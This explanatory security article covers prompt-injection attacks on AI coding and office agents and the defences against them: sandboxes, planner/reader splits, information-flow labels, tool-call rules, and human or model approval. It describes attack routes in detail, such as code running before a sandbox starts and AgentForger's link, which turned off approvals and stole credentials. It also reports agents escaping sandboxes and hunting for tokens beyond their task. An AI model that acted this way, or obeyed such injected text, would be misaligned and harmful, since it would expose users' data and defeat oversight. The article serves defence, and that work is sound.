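| Claude Code | An issue led to code execution and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials | A covert leak through the pre-approved Hugging Face domain, severity 6.0 out of 10 |
| Gemini CLI | The attack got round limits on commands and allowed credential theft | Code execution on the host before the sandbox started, severity 10.0 |
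| Codex | A file of instructions carried the injection from one stage of a job to the next | None mentioned |

Google's CVE Program record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), agrees well with the conference report and credits Elad Meged of Novee as one of two people who reported the flaw. An attacker could put a malicious settings file in a repository. The program that launched the sandbox processed this file first, so the attacker's code ran on the host machine before the sandbox started.

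Anthropic's record describes only a way to leak data. It rates the effect on the system's integrity as none, which would be wrong for a flaw that let an attacker run code. Underhill also says that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned this record. One of those may have fixed the code execution, but the record alone does not confirm this. When the two records appeared in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

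Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review it, and Claude Code ran a hook from the repository's settings file while starting up. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading such settings.

OpenAI responded to the Codex finding by separating the stages of its own jobs and documenting that the instructions file is untrusted input. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other companies whose agents work in several stages may still be exposed.

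### What containment costs

Strict limits can break things that used to work. When Google tightened the rules under which Gemini CLI trusts a folder, it warned in an advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), that automated jobs might be affected. A new allow-list can likewise stop a coding agent from downloading a package it needs. Somebody then has to decide whether to add another domain, which would also be another place stolen credentials could be sent.

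A blocked agent may also look for a way around the restriction. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved, and says that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

To avoid such interruptions, vendors often choose permissive defaults. GitLab, which hosts code and offers its own agents, runs them in a sandbox built on software that Anthropic published. If the sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary system privileges, the agent runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, but GitLab says this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image.

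GitLab's sandbox also allows traffic to the company's own GitLab site, whatever else the administrator forbids. The agent could hardly work without this connection. But Comment and Control used the same kind of connection, so a GitLab customer cannot rely on the allow-list to keep secrets out of comments.

Running an agent in a virtual machine hides some of its activity from security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security staff asked why this software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. The virtual machine that confines Claude also keeps the monitoring software out, so security staff see only one opaque process and not the files Claude opens there. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that these don't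 replace live monitoring. If a poisoned invoice caused a leak inside the virtual machine, the security team might learn of it only after the file had been sent out.

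## Limiting what an agent may do with its access

An attacker can misuse an agent's access without stealing a credential. Suppose a broker holds all the invoice agent's tokens, and a sandbox blocks every host the company has not approved. Hidden text in a supplier's PDF can still lead the agent to search the file store for other suppliers' contracts, replace an account number in the accounting system, or attach a document to a purchase order that the supplier can open. The agent would do any of this through its own connectors, with permissions the company gave it.

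### Why a valid call may still be unwanted

When the accounting system receives a request to change a supplier's bank details, it checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and permits the change. These checks show whose access the request uses, but they can't show whether the employee wanted the change. A hijacked agent, acting as a confused deputy, sends the same request as an agent following the employee's instructions.

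*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a way to misuse access that a user has granted to an agent. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security, a security company, found that the assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar without the user asking for it.

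To catch an unwanted call, software has to compare it with something other than the token, such as the user's original request, a record of where the data came from, or a rule written beforehand.

### Planning before reading

Willison proposed one such design in 2023, under the name Dual LLM. It divides the agent into a planner, which can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reader, which sees the text but has no tools. The invoice job would go like this:

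1. The planner receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the PDF.
2. It writes a plan: extract the invoice's total and purchase order number, fetch that order, compare the totals, create a draft bill and report back.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and passes the PDF to the reader.
4. The reader returns the two values. The software stores them under names such as "total", which the planner can use without seeing what they contain.
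5. The software puts the stored values into the next call.

Hidden text in the PDF can mislead the reader, but it can't add a step to the plan.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea with a planner that writes its plan as code. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on results that arrive while it runs. This makes it secure against injected tool calls but awkward for tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the split to agents that operate a graphical interface, whose planner must write the whole plan before it sees the screen. The plans became useful only after a lot of engineering, which included adding steps to gather information and check assumptions before acting.

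Separating the planner from the reader leaves a gap, because the plan still uses whatever the reader returns. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the plan is to read Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, ask the reader for a reply based on both, and send the reply to the stranger. An instruction in the email makes the reader quote the notes in the reply, so the notes reach the stranger even though the agent takes only the steps originally planned. Rahman and Kim's planner and reader avoided this leak only because their reader never held the secret.

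Anthropic warns of a related mistake in systems with several agents. A main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than it would trust the web page itself, even though the page may have influenced what the report says.

CaMeL therefore also attaches tags to data. In the example above, CaMeL-style tags stop any message containing the notes from reaching the stranger, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that this holds whatever the reader writes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL makes no such checks if its developer supplies no policies. A company that installs the planner and reader without policies would still have the leak.

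### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists call the use of such tags information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

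Data derived from several sources gets a label that combines theirs. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. Because nobody can tell which parts of the context a model used, FIDES labels the model's output as if it were derived from the whole context.

Before each call, ordinary software can make two checks:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it, and the arguments that matter, come from trusted data.
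- Data with permitted readers *S* may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, so that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Kolluri and colleagues allow an outgoing message if it meets either condition, reasoning that a user who asks the agent to send a message means to share its contents. A company with confidential contracts should probably apply the stricter rule of requiring both.

Reading a single PDF would make the planner's whole context untrusted and block every later payment, so FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner, much as the planner-and-reader design does. If the planner needs information from a hidden document, it can send the reader a question whose answer is restricted to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction. It can also open the document itself, but then it can no longer take consequential actions.

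Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes in the last case, which the researchers examined by hand and rejected.)

The zero follows from the design of FIDES, provided the labels are right. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the labels could not miss an attack. In a company, somebody has to decide whether a supplier's comment on a purchase order is trusted, and FIDES will enforce the label even if it is wrong. The guarantee also covers only data passed inside a call. An attacker who can see which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may still infer a little from them.

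The cost was high. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed with no attack under way.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Results on banking tasks suffered because many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment, as intended. A better model recovers some of the loss on other tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo, without separating the two, but the losses with GPT-4o on banking and Slack tasks were larger.

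*SPA* (2026) shows how much of the protection comes from planning alone. Its agent plans first and then applies label checks. Without the checks, attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs. With them, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%. The four attacks that planning missed and the checks stopped were all in banking, where a single successful attack can lose a lot of money.

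### The invoice agent with label checks

Suppose the company applies both checks to the invoice agent. The company treats the employee's request and the supplier's record in the accounting system as trusted, and the PDF as untrusted. The supplier may read its own purchase order, but only the accounts staff may read another supplier's contract.

| Call | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
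| Fetch the purchase order | Order number from the PDF | Runs, because fetching changes nothing |
| Create a draft bill | Account number from the supplier's record, total from the PDF | Runs, because only the account number has to be trusted |
| Change the supplier's account number | New number from the PDF | Blocked, because the number is untrusted |
| Comment on the purchase order | Text based on the order and another supplier's contract | Blocked, because the supplier may not read the contract |

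In the last row, the accounts staff and the supplier may read the order, but only the accounts staff may read the contract. Only the accounts staff may read both, so a comment the supplier can see breaks the rule, however the hidden text worded its request and whether or not it had the agent encode the contract first.

A false total can still reach the draft bill, because the bill has to take its total from the invoice. The comparison with the purchase order should catch most false totals, and a person approves the draft. The checks also block a supplier that really has changed banks. An employee then has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had and enter the new account by hand. I think the company should accept this inconvenience, because a false change of bank details is the most valuable thing an invoice fraudster can get.

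### Fixed rules for the arguments of a call

Rules about tool calls are easier to add than labels, because they need only the tool's name and arguments, whereas labels require every connector to report where its data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts such rules in a program that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice, or to create a draft bill only for the supplier named on the purchase order.

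Nobody could write a new set of rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model do it:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes the first rules before the agent has read anything untrusted.
2. The program checks each call against the current rules and refuses those that don't fit.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not.
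5. If they would not, they take effect at once. If they would, somebody has to approve them.

The third step is open to attack, because the model may be reading the attacker's text when it proposes the change to its permissions. Shi and colleagues' example shows why the step is needed. A user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed, so the agent has to read the email before it can determine which tools it needs. A real task and an injected one arrive by the same route, and the solver can't distinguish them. It guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval.

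On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so here too most of the protection came from decisions made before the agent read the attacker's text. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed them properly. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew about Progent would target the model that proposes the rules.

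In a cruder version that may work almost as well, a model picks the tools a task needs and the software removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results on 76 tasks and found that this reduced attack success to 6.5% without reducing the agent's completion of ordinary tasks. In their own runs, Shi and colleagues found that the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, because this method either allows a tool completely or removes it.

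Rules can't stop an attack that uses only actions they allow. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. In the banking tasks, measured attack success fell from 46.5% to zero with one model, yet injected text still diverted some payments to the user's existing payees. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs.

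A stricter rule blocks more legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees on the same banking tasks. The list stopped seven calls that the attacker had prompted, but it also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Both models resisted every attack without the list, so adding it lowered the benchmark's score for completed tasks without improving its score for security. The test covered only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each condition. A company that rarely takes on new suppliers would lose much less than a fifth of its work.

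### Asking a person

All these designs send some decisions to a person, which helps only if the person reads the prompt. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These percentages alone don't show carelessness, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands and a careful user would also accept nearly all of them.

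Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures carelessness more directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the artificial environment, so I hope an accountant approving a real payment would do better. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the drop in refusals over a session.

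An agent should therefore ask a person few questions, and only ones they can answer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, which suggests that they read them. Labels can also reduce the number of questions. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 48.2 approvals across the completed tasks when an agent had to ask before every consequential action, and 18.8 when it used FIDES. They argue that earlier comparisons treated labels unfairly, because the unprotected agents that completed more tasks would, in any serious business, have to keep stopping to ask for approval. Without human help, the agent that always asked completed 24.3% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, their own improvement on FIDES.

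Prudentia gets part of its advantage by letting the user vouch for a document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. This would be dangerous with a poisoned PDF, because an employee who sees an ordinary invoice could vouch for it and so make white text hidden on a white background trusted too. To prevent this, the approval screen would have to show the text the software extracted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to later work. Their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo also assumes that a person would spot and refuse a malicious call.

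For the invoice agent, one good approval request at the end is more useful than many during the task. The screen for approving the draft bill should show the account number, where it came from and whether the company has paid that account before.

### Asking another model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second model that approves or blocks each risky action. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an injection.

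In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. One agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to.

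No attacker was involved in the cases behind the 17% figure, so it does not measure resistance to prompt injection. In another test, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. That test comes closer to measuring resistance, but it too checked only whether the second model recognised a bad action. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that people had mostly let through.

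Anthropic later commissioned a real injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated approval in general. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

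The second model can see that the invoice agent is about to put a certain account number in a draft bill, but not whether the number came from the supplier's record or from the PDF. Labels record the number's source. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation but considers it worth accepting for the protection that the model's restricted view provides. It also says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

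### AgentForger

AgentForger, a Zenity Labs attack from July 2026, used a link rather than a poisoned document. One click on the link created an agent that obeyed an attacker's emails. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees build by describing what they want in a chat.

According to The Decoder, the page for building an agent accepted instructions in its web address and ran them as soon as the page opened. If a logged-in employee clicked the attacker's link, the builder followed the attacker's instructions to attach the employee's existing connectors and set every approval to "Never ask". No new consent screen appeared because the connectors already had permission. Even the preview, which looks like a test, acted on the employee's real accounts.

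In Zenity's demonstration, the agent listed the company's staff and projects, found a board presentation mentioning planned layoffs, and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page from the employee's own Teams account. When told it was taking part in a data-protection exercise, the agent searched Slack for "pass:" and emailed the attacker a database username and password. The attack exposed these stored credentials but not the connectors' own tokens.

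Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the address that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody had detected any abuse.

The human approvals failed here because the instructions that needed approval could also turn it off. A company should keep approval settings where no agent or prompt can change them. The three designs described above would also have difficulty stopping this attack, because they all trust the user's message. The attacker's instructions arrived as the user's message, so a planner would have planned the theft, and Progent would have written rules to allow it. Labels could have helped only if OpenAI had treated text from a web address as untrusted until the employee confirmed it.

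### Whether to remove one of the three conditions

Willison offers a simpler rule, that no single session should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Zenity applied the same test to AgentForger, where the link supplied the untrusted content, the connectors supplied the private data, and email was the way to send it out.

The rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. A company can also apply it today by switching off tools, without labels or a solver. The invoice agent loses only web access, comments that suppliers can see, and images or links in its reports.

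Other jobs are harder to divide. An assistant that answers email needs to read strangers' messages, know the user's business and write back, and it can't do the job without all three. The table of FIDES results gives an idea of how much a blunt rule can limit an agent. The ordinary agent with label checks can't take most consequential actions once it has read anything untrusted, and it completed 20% of the Slack tasks instead of 93.3%. FIDES applied the same restrictions call by call and completed 47.6%. OpenAI's protection for links in ChatGPT is a similar compromise, which allows links but asks the user when private information is about to leave through one.

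Since the advice concerns only theft, the invoice agent needs a rule about account numbers as well.

Companies can easily misjudge which conditions a session meets. For example, Miggo Security used a calendar to send data out through Gemini, although a calendar looks like a source of private data. Memory is a bigger problem because it can carry an attacker's text from one session into another, as in the ZombieAgent attack. Sessions stay separate only if those that read untrusted content save nothing, or if the software still treats whatever they save as untrusted.
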